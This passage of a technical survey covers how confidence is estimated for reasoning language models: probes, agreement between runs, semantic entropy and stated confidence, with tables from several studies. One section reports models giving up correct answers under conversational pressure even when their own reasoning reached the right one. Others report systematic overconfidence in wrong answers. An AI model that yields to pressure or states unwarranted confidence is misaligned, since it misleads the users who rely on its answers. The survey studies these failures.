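A probe is a small model that predicts from another model's internal states whether that model's answer is right. It can use information that the token probabilities don't reflect. It requires access to the model's weights and, for training, a set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits a response into its intermediate claims and its conclusion. A probe with about 2 million trainable parameters reads the states for every token, with the tokens of the conclusion marked. It produces a first confidence score by comparing the representation of the conclusion with that of the whole response. A second stage adjusts this score using further evidence about the chain, including a larger judge model's assessment of whether each step is sound and supports the conclusion.

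They trained the probe on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, then applied it to three other question sets. The model tested was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives AUROCs. SAPLMA is an earlier, simpler probe.

| Test | Mean token entropy | SAPLMA | ChainUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.513 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| StrategyQA | 0.383 | 0.714 | 0.751 |
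| bAbI | 0.477 | 0.641 | 0.658 |
| MuSiQue | 0.497 | 0.604 | 0.625 |

Both probes clearly beat token entropy, which was no better than guessing. The simpler probe achieved most of that improvement by itself. Both probes did much worse on two of the three new tests than on the one they were trained on.

The second stage reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.011, from 0.020 with a standard recalibration method, and reduced the Brier score far more, from 0.157 to 0.049. An improvement of that size requires separating right from wrong answers much better than the probe did, so most of it probably comes from the judge. Yu and colleagues used the same judge to decide which answers counted as correct, so the calibrated score may partly predict the judge's verdicts rather than correctness. They also tuned the second stage on validation data from each new test, so its calibration there relied on data from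 those tests.

Althoubi fitted a combined score on Gemma-3 models and applied it to Olmo-3 models without such tuning. Its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself, though transfers between model families mostly preserved the ranking of answers. A user who changes models should therefore expect to recalibrate. It is unclear whether ChainUQ would work on long reasoning traces, because its main results come from an instruction-tuned model prompted to reason in steps.

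### When the answer contradicts the trace

Signals from the trace are useful only if the answer follows from it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found that when a conversation pressures a model to abandon a correct answer, the trace can still reach the right conclusion while the final answer is wrong.

One study examined the first wrong answer that Qwen3-32B gave on questions it had initially got right. With reasoning on, about half of the traces behind those wrong answers still concluded the correct answer (50.7% on one multiple-choice set and 50.0% on another). With reasoning off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. However, reasoning also made the model much less likely to abandon a right answer. On the first set, it abandoned 12.0% of its right answers with reasoning on and 30.1% with it off, so these mismatches affected about 6% of the questions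 with reasoning on and 4% with it off. A second judge model, GPT-4o, read 100 of the mismatched traces and found the same conclusion in 86 of them. It found no clear conclusion in 13 others.

In 84% of mismatches, the correct letter was the most likely one just after the trace, but the model then produced another letter. The correct letter's average probability across all mismatches was 0.82. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that something overrides the trace as the model writes its answer. Chance may explain some of the cases, because the researchers selected runs with wrong final answers, and sampling will sometimes pick an unlikely letter.

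When the trace and the answer disagree, a high score for the trace would lend false support to the answer. Anyone who can read the trace can check for such a mismatch and treat it as a warning. Correcting the answer automatically is riskier. When Li, Krishnan and Padman had the model rewrite mismatched answers to agree with the trace, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the first set and 1.7 on the second, because traces written under pressure often contained both the right and the wrong option.

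## Estimating confidence from agreement between runs

After a long trace, the answer-token probability mostly measures how well the answer fits the trace. Asking the question again avoids this problem because each new run starts with a new trace. If the answers differ, the model was uncertain, even if each run looks certain on its own. But every extra run requires generating another full trace, and repetition does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

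### What agreement estimates

Agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer. It estimates P(a | x), the probability that the model gives answer a to question x, because each run samples its own chain of thought. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of small models on hard science questions, likewise argues that answers vary between runs because the chain of thought varies, not because of the answer token at the end.

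The estimate is rough when there are few runs. In the earlier example, a model answers 12 with probability 0.70 and 15 with probability 0.30. With two runs, the share giving the most common answer is either 100% or 50%. The runs agree 58% of the time (0.70² + 0.30²), including 9% of the time on 15, the less likely answer. Over many such pairs, the average share is 79%, above the true 70% because counting only the most common answer raises the estimate. With eight runs the average falls to 72%, but a single estimate can still easily be 15 points off.

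Coarse scores also limit discrimination. With two runs,

AUROC = 0.5 + (agreement rate on right answers − agreement rate on wrong answers) / 2

If the two runs agree on 95% of the questions the model gets right and on 55% of those it gets wrong, the AUROC is 0.70. All questions on which the runs agree have the same score, so a user cannot tell which to check first.

### Semantic entropy for free text

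Counting identical answers works for numbers and option letters, but in free text "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to handle such cases. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the method as sampling several responses, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups.

A separate language model groups responses by checking whether they imply each other. "Paris, in 1889" implies "Paris", but not the other way round, so they go into different groups. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) requires the probability of implication to be above 0.5 in both directions. It then calculates the entropy from the share of responses in each group and divides it by log K, where K is the number of responses. This gives a score between 0 (all the same meaning) and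 1 (all different). If eight responses split 5–3, agreement is 62.5% and the score is 0.32. If they split 5–2–1, agreement is still 62.5%, but the score rises to 0.43 because the three responses outside the largest group have two different meanings.

For short answers, entropy can be computed directly, without a grouping model. Althoubi did this with eight final answers per question and found average AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.88 across eight models. For free text, the method works only if the responses vary enough. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that instruction-tuned models may give much the same response each time even when they are uncertain.

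### When every run makes the same mistake

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in every run. They compared the answer at temperature 0 with 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for detecting these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between runs.

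The low figure follows almost directly from the definition, since an error repeated in every run gets the most confident score possible. The frequency of these self-consistent errors is more informative. As instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models increased in size, errors that varied between runs became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the errors that remain in a larger model are harder to find by rerunning it.

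A second model may help detect errors that a model repeats across runs. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues used this difference by training a probe on a second model's internal states, which improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested.

Reasoning makes shared mistakes more likely among the errors that remain. Althoubi measured this with the probability that two wrong runs on the same question give the same answer. If n runs are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, that probability is

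C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Five wrong runs that split 3–2 between two answers have a C of 0.4. Switching on reasoning in the same Qwen3 weights raised C in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests). For the 8-billion-parameter model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. C also rose on the problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so harder problems alone don't explain the increase.

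Reasoning also leaves fewer errors. The share of problems that fewer than half of the runs got right fell from 37% to 14%. Overall, agreement became a modestly worse confidence signal. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The direction of the change varied between tests.

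Whether agreement between runs indicates accuracy can depend on how the model was trained. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compares models on problems unlike their training data, with 16 runs each. For one training method, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 60% to 89% as agreement increased beyond 60%. For another, it fell from 53% to 43%. A user cannot assume that high agreement means high accuracy without testing the model on questions with known answers.

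### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Del and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how confidence estimates based on agreement improve with more runs. They tested gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks, running each question ten times. Each run ended with an answer and a stated confidence from 1 to 100. To estimate performance with K runs, they repeatedly drew K of the ten runs for each question and computed the AUROC over all questions in the task.

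They compared three scores. The first was agreement, and the second was stated confidence averaged over the runs that gave the most common answer. The third was a plain average of the two:

combined = ½ · agreement + ½ · average stated confidence

The table gives AUROCs multiplied by 100, averaged over models and tasks.

| Area | Stated, K = 1 | Stated, K = 8 | Agreement, K = 2 | Agreement, K = 8 | Combined, K = 2 | Combined, K = 8 |
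|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 71.3 | 81.4 | 70.6 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Science (8 tasks) | 73.8 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities (6 tasks) | 68.5 | 72.6 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

In all three areas, the combined score did better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight. Going from two runs to eight improved the combined score's performance by only 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 points in the other two areas. More runs also improved the answers a little. In mathematics, the most common of eight answers was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a single run.

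The combination works well at K = 2 because agreement between two runs has only two possible values, and stated confidence ranks the questions that share a value. Agreement adds 0.5 to the combined score if the runs agree and 0.25 if they do not. Stated confidence would have to differ by more than 50 points to reverse that order, so the score mostly sorts questions by agreement first and then by stated confidence. For example, two agreeing runs score 0.95 if their stated confidence averages 90% and 0.825 if it averages 65%. A disagreeing pair scores 0.70 if the chosen answer has 90% stated confidence.

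The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals had some weight. The two signals ranked questions most differently with few runs and more similarly as runs were added, which fits the shrinking gains.

AIME accounts for much of the apparent advantage in mathematics, since it makes up a third of the average despite having only 60 problems. On AIME, the AUROC of stated confidence started at 66.4, while agreement reached 82.6 with two runs and 90.0 with eight. These figures are fragile. For example, gpt-oss-20b's most common answer over eight runs was right on 98.2% of the problems, so its AUROC depends on about one wrong answer. On the other two mathematics tasks, the average was 81.6 for two combined runs and 81.2 for stated confidence over eight, so two runs matched eight but did not clearly beat them.

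Leaving out AIME also reduces the gain in mathematics from using two combined runs instead of one stated confidence. The gain falls from 12.9 points to 7.9, close to the 6.4 points in science and the humanities. The results without AIME give less support to Del and colleagues' suggestion that the signals work best in mathematics because developers concentrate reinforcement learning there.

Law was a different kind of exception. Stated confidence was close to useless there, with an AUROC of 57.4 from one run and 59.4 from eight, while agreement rose from 61.4 with two runs to 66.8 with eight. Combining both signals over two runs scored 65.4, slightly less than agreement alone over eight. Lucky guesses do not explain these low scores. Althoubi derives the highest AUROC any signal can reach if a model guesses evenly among the options whenever it does not know the answer. With ten options and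 the models' 47% accuracy in law, that limit is about 94.

With eight runs, agreement also narrowly overtook stated confidence in physics and engineering, so it was ahead on four of the 17 tasks. The study's statistical errors understate the uncertainty about these comparisons because they leave out the variation from the choice of questions, and because any two sets of eight runs drawn from the same ten share at least six runs.

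Instead of running the model a second time, a user could have it review its first trace and rate the answer. The best version of this method scored 73.8 in mathematics, far below the 84.2 from a second run with the combined score. Althoubi, however, found that a fitted combination of six signals did no better than agreement alone on tests that were not used to fit it. His combination did not include a stated confidence figure, and he used eight runs, which already make agreement a much finer measure.

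### Does reasoning make agreement less reliable?

Del and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology. For the same number of tokens, agreement between runs was a markedly weaker measure of confidence at high effort. Welch and colleagues, whose study differed in almost every part of its design, concluded instead that agreement stays reliable when models reason and often improves.

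| | Del and colleagues | Welch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | three text models trained to reason | four vision-language models prompted to reason, and one trained to |
| Runs | up to eight, drawn from ten | ten |
| Main metric | AUROC (guessing gives 0.5) | PRR (guessing gives 0) |
| Tasks | 17, all in text | 4, all with images |
| Baseline for agreement | stated confidence from the same runs; low effort at equal token cost | the same model answering directly; answer-token probabilities |

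The metrics are unlikely to explain the conflict, since both measure only ranking. The baselines matter more. At low effort, a model writes shorter traces, so the same number of tokens buys more runs and a finer agreement score. That comparison measures value for money. Welch and colleagues kept the number of runs at ten and compared reasoning with no reasoning at all, which produced these PRRs for agreement in Qwen3-VL-8B:

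| Test | Instruct, direct answer | Instruct, prompted to reason | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Prompting the other three models to reason also made agreement better at ranking answers on three tests and worse on the pet images. Part of the improvement came from a poor baseline. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the Instruct model's direct answers were right 38.5% of the time, and its calibration error implies that about 91% of its runs agreed on average. Reasoning raised accuracy to 48% and lowered average agreement to about 82%, so there was more disagreement to rank answers by.

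Agreement between runs usually did better than a single stated confidence, the only comparison that both studies allow. With eight runs, agreement in the text models had a higher AUROC than a single stated confidence in all three areas. With ten runs, the Thinking model's agreement did better than a single stated confidence on every test except the pet images. In the text study, however, agreement did worse than stated confidence when both used the same number of runs.

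The studies therefore do not conflict on whether agreement is useful. Whether reasoning makes it a better or worse guide to confidence seems to depend on what the model does with reasoning off. On most image tasks, agreement was more useful when the model reasoned than when it gave only an answer. On text, Althoubi found that reasoning made agreement slightly less useful when the number of runs was equal, but his models could still write out their working on mathematics problems with reasoning off. Separating the possible causes of this difference would require testing one model on both text and images with the same baselines.

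### Reducing the cost of repeated runs

A server can process repeated runs in parallel, so eight answers need not take eight times as long as one, but each trace still adds to the total price.

The simplest way to use fewer runs is to stop once the answer looks settled. Adaptive Consistency draws runs one at a time and stops when the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. Another rule, which *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews, stops when all the most recent answers agree. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses token probabilities, so confident responses count for more. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) can stop after one solution in words and one in program code if they give the same answer.

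These rules are designed to preserve the winning answer, but they can distort agreement as a measure of confidence. Suppose a rule stops after three matching answers. For the model that answers 12 with probability 0.70 and 15 with probability 0.30, the first three runs match 37% of the time, so sampling stops with 100% agreement. The number of runs before stopping is still informative, but a user would need questions with known answers to convert it into a probability.

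*Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead saves tokens by stopping some runs early. It starts 32 runs in parallel and checks them at fixed points. It records the answers of finished runs and stops the unfinished ones with the highest proportion of words such as "Wait" and "perhaps". In the paper's data, wrong runs averaged 16,128 tokens and right ones 5,575, so the runs it stops tend to be both long and wrong.

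Across six reasoning models and four mathematics tests, accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 94.4% for a vote among 32 full runs, and total computation fell by 28.8%. Adaptive Consistency had an accuracy of 94.3% and saved more computation on easy tests but less on hard ones. Park and colleagues measured only accuracy. On average, fewer than 20 of the 32 runs voted, and the missing votes came from the hesitant runs, so agreement among the remaining runs would probably overstate the model's confidence.

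Runs can also share part of a trace. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. This takes roughly a quarter of the tokens of a new trace. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 66.0% of its right answers but only 22.3% of its wrong ones. Voting that gave reproduced answers more weight needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off.

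The check also distinguishes between runs on the same question, which ordinary agreement does only by counting votes. Across five models and four tests, its AUROC within questions was 0.54 to 0.80, compared with 0.44 to 0.61 for stated confidence. Del and colleagues pooled different questions when calculating AUROC, which helps explain why stated confidence did better in their results.

Rewriting the ending tests only the last quarter of the reasoning. If the model made its mistake early, every continuation builds on that mistake and may reach the same answer. The method also requires restarting a trace from a chosen point, which users of the leading closed models cannot do.

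## How well reasoning models state their own confidence

Even users of closed models can ask a model how sure it is. Most studies measure this stated confidence on a single run, although averaging over several runs improves the estimate. Reasoning models usually state high confidence, including when they are wrong. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes stated confidence more or less trustworthy, largely because they used different questions, prompts and measures.

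### How a trace could help or mislead

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for an answer followed by a number from 0 to 100. Some researchers ask for a probability between 0 and 1, or offer a list of phrases such as "Likely", each standing for a range of probabilities. Others get the answer first and ask about confidence in a second message. In every case the model states its confidence after the reasoning trace, so the trace can affect the stated confidence.

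A long trace can help by recording reasons for doubt. In the earlier example, a model gets 12 by one approach and 15 by another. If the model tries both in the same trace, the trace contains both answers when the model writes its confidence. If it tries only one, every line supports the same answer, and the trace can read like a proof even when the first step was wrong.

### Comparisons with instruction-tuned models

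*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned counterparts from the same four families. Every model got the same instructions to reason step by step, assess its confidence, and then choose one of ten classes ranging from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence on their own, so the researchers inserted a sentence to start the assessment. The six sets of 1,000 questions covered factual recall, mathematics and other academic subjects.

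The researchers counted 33 of 36 comparisons in which the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Their full tables show a fourth exception, where a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a slightly worse ECE on mathematics than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094). Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, also have identical figures in every column of the main results, probably because one row is a copy of the other. That would leave 30 separate comparisons, and the reasoning model would still do better in most of them.

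Higher accuracy does not explain all of the improvement. On the general-knowledge set TriviaQA, the distilled model and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were about equally accurate (72.7% and 71.8%), but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence classes for more than 80% of its answers. The distilled model spread its answers over more classes, though it rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

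Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the trace mattered by editing the distilled model's traces and having it state its answer and confidence again. They used GPT-4.1 to remove hedging phrases such as "I think" from one version, and alternatives and backtracking from another.

| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
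| Full | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No explicit self-assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Telling the model to think about its own confidence made little difference. Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the trace hurt calibration most, leaving ECE about as high as with no trace. The edited trace kept only the text that supported the final answer, so this is direct evidence that a one-sided trace leads to overconfidence.

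The effect on discrimination was much smaller. GPT-4.1 edited only the part of the trace before the self-assessment, so the second row is the closest comparison. Against that row, AUROC fell slightly on one set and rose slightly on the other. Removing the hedges could even improve AUROC while making calibration worse. Without the hedges, the model stated almost only 95% or 65% on TriviaQA, and the answers it rated 95% were mostly right. Hedging phrases evidently bring the stated number closer to the true success rate, but they are not needed for telling right answers from wrong ones.

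When Yoon and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models three sample traces from the distilled model to imitate, all three became better calibrated. The ECE of GLM-4-32B on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and the other two improved less. Imitating the style of the traces therefore provides at least part of the advantage without any reasoning training.

### Factual questions and the form of the request

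*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models from different stages of training. It tested three models at each of two sizes: an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a version of the distilled model that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. It also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. Each model gave its confidence as a percentage after its answer. The table shows ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

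| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 0.752 (9.7%) | 0.411 (39.4%) | 0.623 (5.3%) | 0.438 (35.2%) |
| Distilled 32B | 0.240 (65.7%) | 0.217 (62.6%) | 0.702 (7.3%) | 0.483 (36.3%) |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, with added RL | 0.183 (51.3%) | 0.174 (63.6%) | 0.624 (6.8%) | 0.442 (36.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 (23.0%) | 0.354 (48.5%) | 0.515 (21.4%) | 0.356 (52.4%) |
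| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 (68.0%) | 0.082 (68.7%) | 0.324 (29.7%) | 0.299 (53.5%) |

On mathematics and science, calibration improved at each stage of training. On SimpleQA and FreshQA, two tests of factual knowledge, distillation made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning only brought it back to about where it started. DeepSeek-R1's calibration improved on all four tests.

Some of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy alone. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence on AIME was about 85% for the instruction-tuned model and 90% for the distilled one. The distilled model's ECE was much lower because it solved far more problems, not because it was less confident. Skywork-OR1's average confidence was lower, at most about 70%. AUROC on AIME also rose across the three models,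 from 0.70 to 0.81 to 0.93, so stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, AUROC was about 0.61 for all three.

The reasoning models also declined to answer far less often. Over the two factual tests, the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, the distilled model 76 and Skywork-OR1 63. The distilled model got only 3.7% of the extra questions it answered right. Reasoning models do not always decline less often, since Zeng and colleagues cite earlier tests in which OpenAI's o1 declined more often than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

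The ECE figures leave out unanswered questions, which favours a model that declines hard questions. On the questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models attempted, the gap was smaller: 0.591 for the instruction-tuned model, 0.640 for the distilled one and 0.600 for Skywork-OR1.

Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. tested the same distilled model on factual questions and reached opposite conclusions about its calibration. One reason is that the questions differed in difficulty. A model that rarely states confidence below 55% can be well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, but not on SimpleQA, where it is right 7% of the time.

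The form of the request also affects calibration. Yoon and colleagues repeated their test but asked for a plain probability instead of one of the ten classes, and most of the models became worse calibrated. The figures below are ECEs.

| Model | TriviaQA, ten classes | TriviaQA, plain number | NonambigQA, ten classes | NonambigQA, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.374 |
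| Distilled 32B | 0.042 | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.380 |
| GLM-4-32B, instruction-tuned | 0.084 | 0.103 | 0.246 | 0.217 |
| GLM-Z1-32B, reasoning | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.209 | 0.306 |

When asked to state their confidence as plain numbers, both reasoning models had a worse ECE than their counterparts on NonambigQA, the harder of the two sets. Their AUROC was still higher on both sets, by 0.05 to 0.10. Their advantage in ranking answers therefore depends less on how confidence is requested than their advantage in calibration does.

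A second message about confidence also changed how the models compared. On AIME, it cut the ECE of the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model from 0.752 to 0.289 and that of the distilled model from 0.240 to 0.193, which closed most of the gap between them. On SimpleQA, it raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.324 to 0.551, slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3's 0.500.

### Whether more reasoning causes overconfidence

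Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) on five question sets. The models typically stated more than 85% confidence, even on wrong answers. They looked well calibrated on easy sets and badly calibrated on hard ones, as one would expect if their confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The study included no instruction-tuned models for comparison, so its results do not show whether reasoning training improved or worsened calibration.

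The researchers also varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini from low to high. They concluded that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but average ECE across the five sets improved. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose more than accuracy did. When Mei and colleagues published the work in March 2026, they added to the abstract that their tests focused on knowledge-intensive tasks.

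The best evidence for the study's conclusion comes from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. When every answer is wrong, expected calibration error (ECE) equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so more reasoning made both models more confident in wrong answers. But their confidence in right answers may have risen as much or more, in which case stated confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well as before. The study can't show whether this happened, because it measured only calibration error.

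Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, did measure the ranking. They gave the distilled 32-billion-parameter model 270 open questions and varied trace length, starting from no reasoning, with the method Zhou and colleagues used, a set budget and the word "Wait". For comparison, they sampled ten direct answers per question, which takes about as many tokens as a 200-token trace, and computed semantic entropy from them.

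| Method | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, facts | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200-token trace | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten direct answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

When the model answered straight away, its stated confidence was high and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 over all the questions. A short reasoning trace made confidence much better at separating the two, even on factual questions, where accuracy hardly changed. With traces of 3,400 tokens, AUROC over all the questions reached about 0.85. But the model remained overconfident. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, its confidence still averaged about 80% on wrong answers, compared with about 95% on right ones.

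Semantic entropy ranked answers better than stated confidence did for the same number of tokens, but the comparison is uneven because semantic entropy was used to rate the most common direct answer, while stated confidence was used to rate an answer reached by reasoning. In mathematics, the reasoned answers were right more than twice as often as the direct ones.

These studies suggest that some reasoning is much better than none, and that the benefit then levels off. Yoon and colleagues stopped traces at successive points and found that the calibration of reasoning models mostly improved steadily up to the natural end. Appending "Wait" after that point brought no reliable gain. The evidence that further reasoning harms calibration is limited to factual questions and persistent errors. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) does not firmly support it. The study tested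 instruction-tuned models on 47 questions, and it reports an ECE of 0.015 with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.245, which is impossible because ECE can never be smaller than that gap.

Zeng and colleagues found that models stated lower confidence after longer traces, and that this pattern was strongest in DeepSeek-R1. They did not control trace length, so harder questions may explain both the longer traces and the lower confidence.

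### Self-knowledge or reading the trace

A model could produce a confidence figure in two ways. Its internal states might carry a signal of how likely it is to be right, which it then reports. Or it might have no usable signal and estimate its confidence from the text it has just written, much as an outside reader would.

Podolak and Verma tested the second possibility by giving the traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers each trace considered and estimated how likely DeepSeek's model was to give each one. They used the entropy of these estimates as a measure of doubt. With traces of 3,400 tokens, this entropy had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.851 for the confidence that DeepSeek's model stated. They concluded that DeepSeek's model has no direct access to its uncertainty and has to make it explicit by writing.

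The result does show that a reader with access to the trace can produce an equally useful score without asking the model for one. It does not establish the stronger conclusion. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often marked different answers as doubtful. The reader may also have used its own knowledge of the subject. And if an internal signal affects what the model writes, for example by making it hedge when unsure, the reader would pick up that signal from the trace.

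Even without a reasoning trace, the model's confidence was somewhat informative. Its AUROC was 0.66 on facts in this study and 0.69 on TriviaQA in the tests by Yoon and colleagues. The probes described earlier also predicted correctness from the internal states of an instruction-tuned model, so such states can contain information that a model doesn't put into words. A cautious reading is that reasoning helps a model express its uncertainty, and that nobody has yet shown how much of the stated confidence comes from introspection.

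If stated confidence depends on the trace, a critical second reading of the trace might make that confidence more accurate. Mei and colleagues gave each trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. A neutral request slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE). Asking the copy to find flaws lowered ECE on most datasets, especially SimpleQA. The gains came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. A second reading should therefore be tested on each model before it is relied on.

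### Doubt in the wording of the trace

People who can read a trace may also judge confidence from its tone. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured whether that tone matches the model's internal confidence. This is a different matter from whether the answer is right. For each step sᵢ of a trace, a judge model scored how decisive the wording was, D, and the researchers compared this with an estimate of internal confidence, C:

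F(sᵢ) = 1 − |D(sᵢ) − C(sᵢ)|

If a step's wording has a decisiveness of 0.6 and the internal estimate C is 0.9, the step's faithfulness F is 0.7. The researchers estimated C in three ways. The first combined token probabilities with hidden states and carried doubt forward from earlier steps. The second rescaled the token formula of Fu and colleagues to run from 0 to 1. The third restarted the model ten times from just before the step and counted how often it wrote something consistent with the original.

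To isolate the effect of training, they compared two instruction-tuned models with versions that other researchers had trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, using the first estimate of C. The last column summarises F over the range of confidence each model used.

| Model | Median tokens | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
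|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 800 | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Same base, trained on traces | 7,300 | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 800 | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Same base, trained on traces | 8,100 | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

Training on reasoning traces made the models sound much less sure, while their internal confidence estimates rose slightly. Gani and colleagues conclude that the models learned a hesitant style that does not reflect their uncertainty. Two prompts meant to make the wording more faithful to the models' confidence left faithfulness almost unchanged, although one had worked well on instruction-tuned models.

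This conclusion depends on the internal estimates, which disagreed with one another. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token formula but only 0.10 with the restarts. Token probabilities are also a weak standard, since a model can assign a probability near 1 to the word "maybe". And F depends more on whether decisiveness and the internal estimate are close in level than on whether they rise and fall together. Wording with a constant decisiveness of 0.75 would score at least 0.9 whenever the internal estimate was between 0.65 and 0.85.

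The results therefore do not contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that hedging phrases helped the distilled model state a final confidence closer to its accuracy. Hesitant wording may be useful evidence about the answer even when it does not match token probabilities. A decisive tone can still be misleading, however. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had an average decisiveness of 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, but got only 6% of them right.

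### Newer models, and whether they act on their confidence

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, though none of the strongest from late 2026. The prompt offered one point for a right answer, a stated penalty for a wrong one and nothing for abstaining. These are the average results over all the penalties.

| Model | HLE, average confidence | HLE, ECE | GPQA Diamond, ECE |
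|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 85.8% | 0.740 | 0.144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.3% | 0.494 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 93.4% | 0.822 | 0.210 |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.7% | 0.567 | 0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6% | 0.506 | 0.058 |

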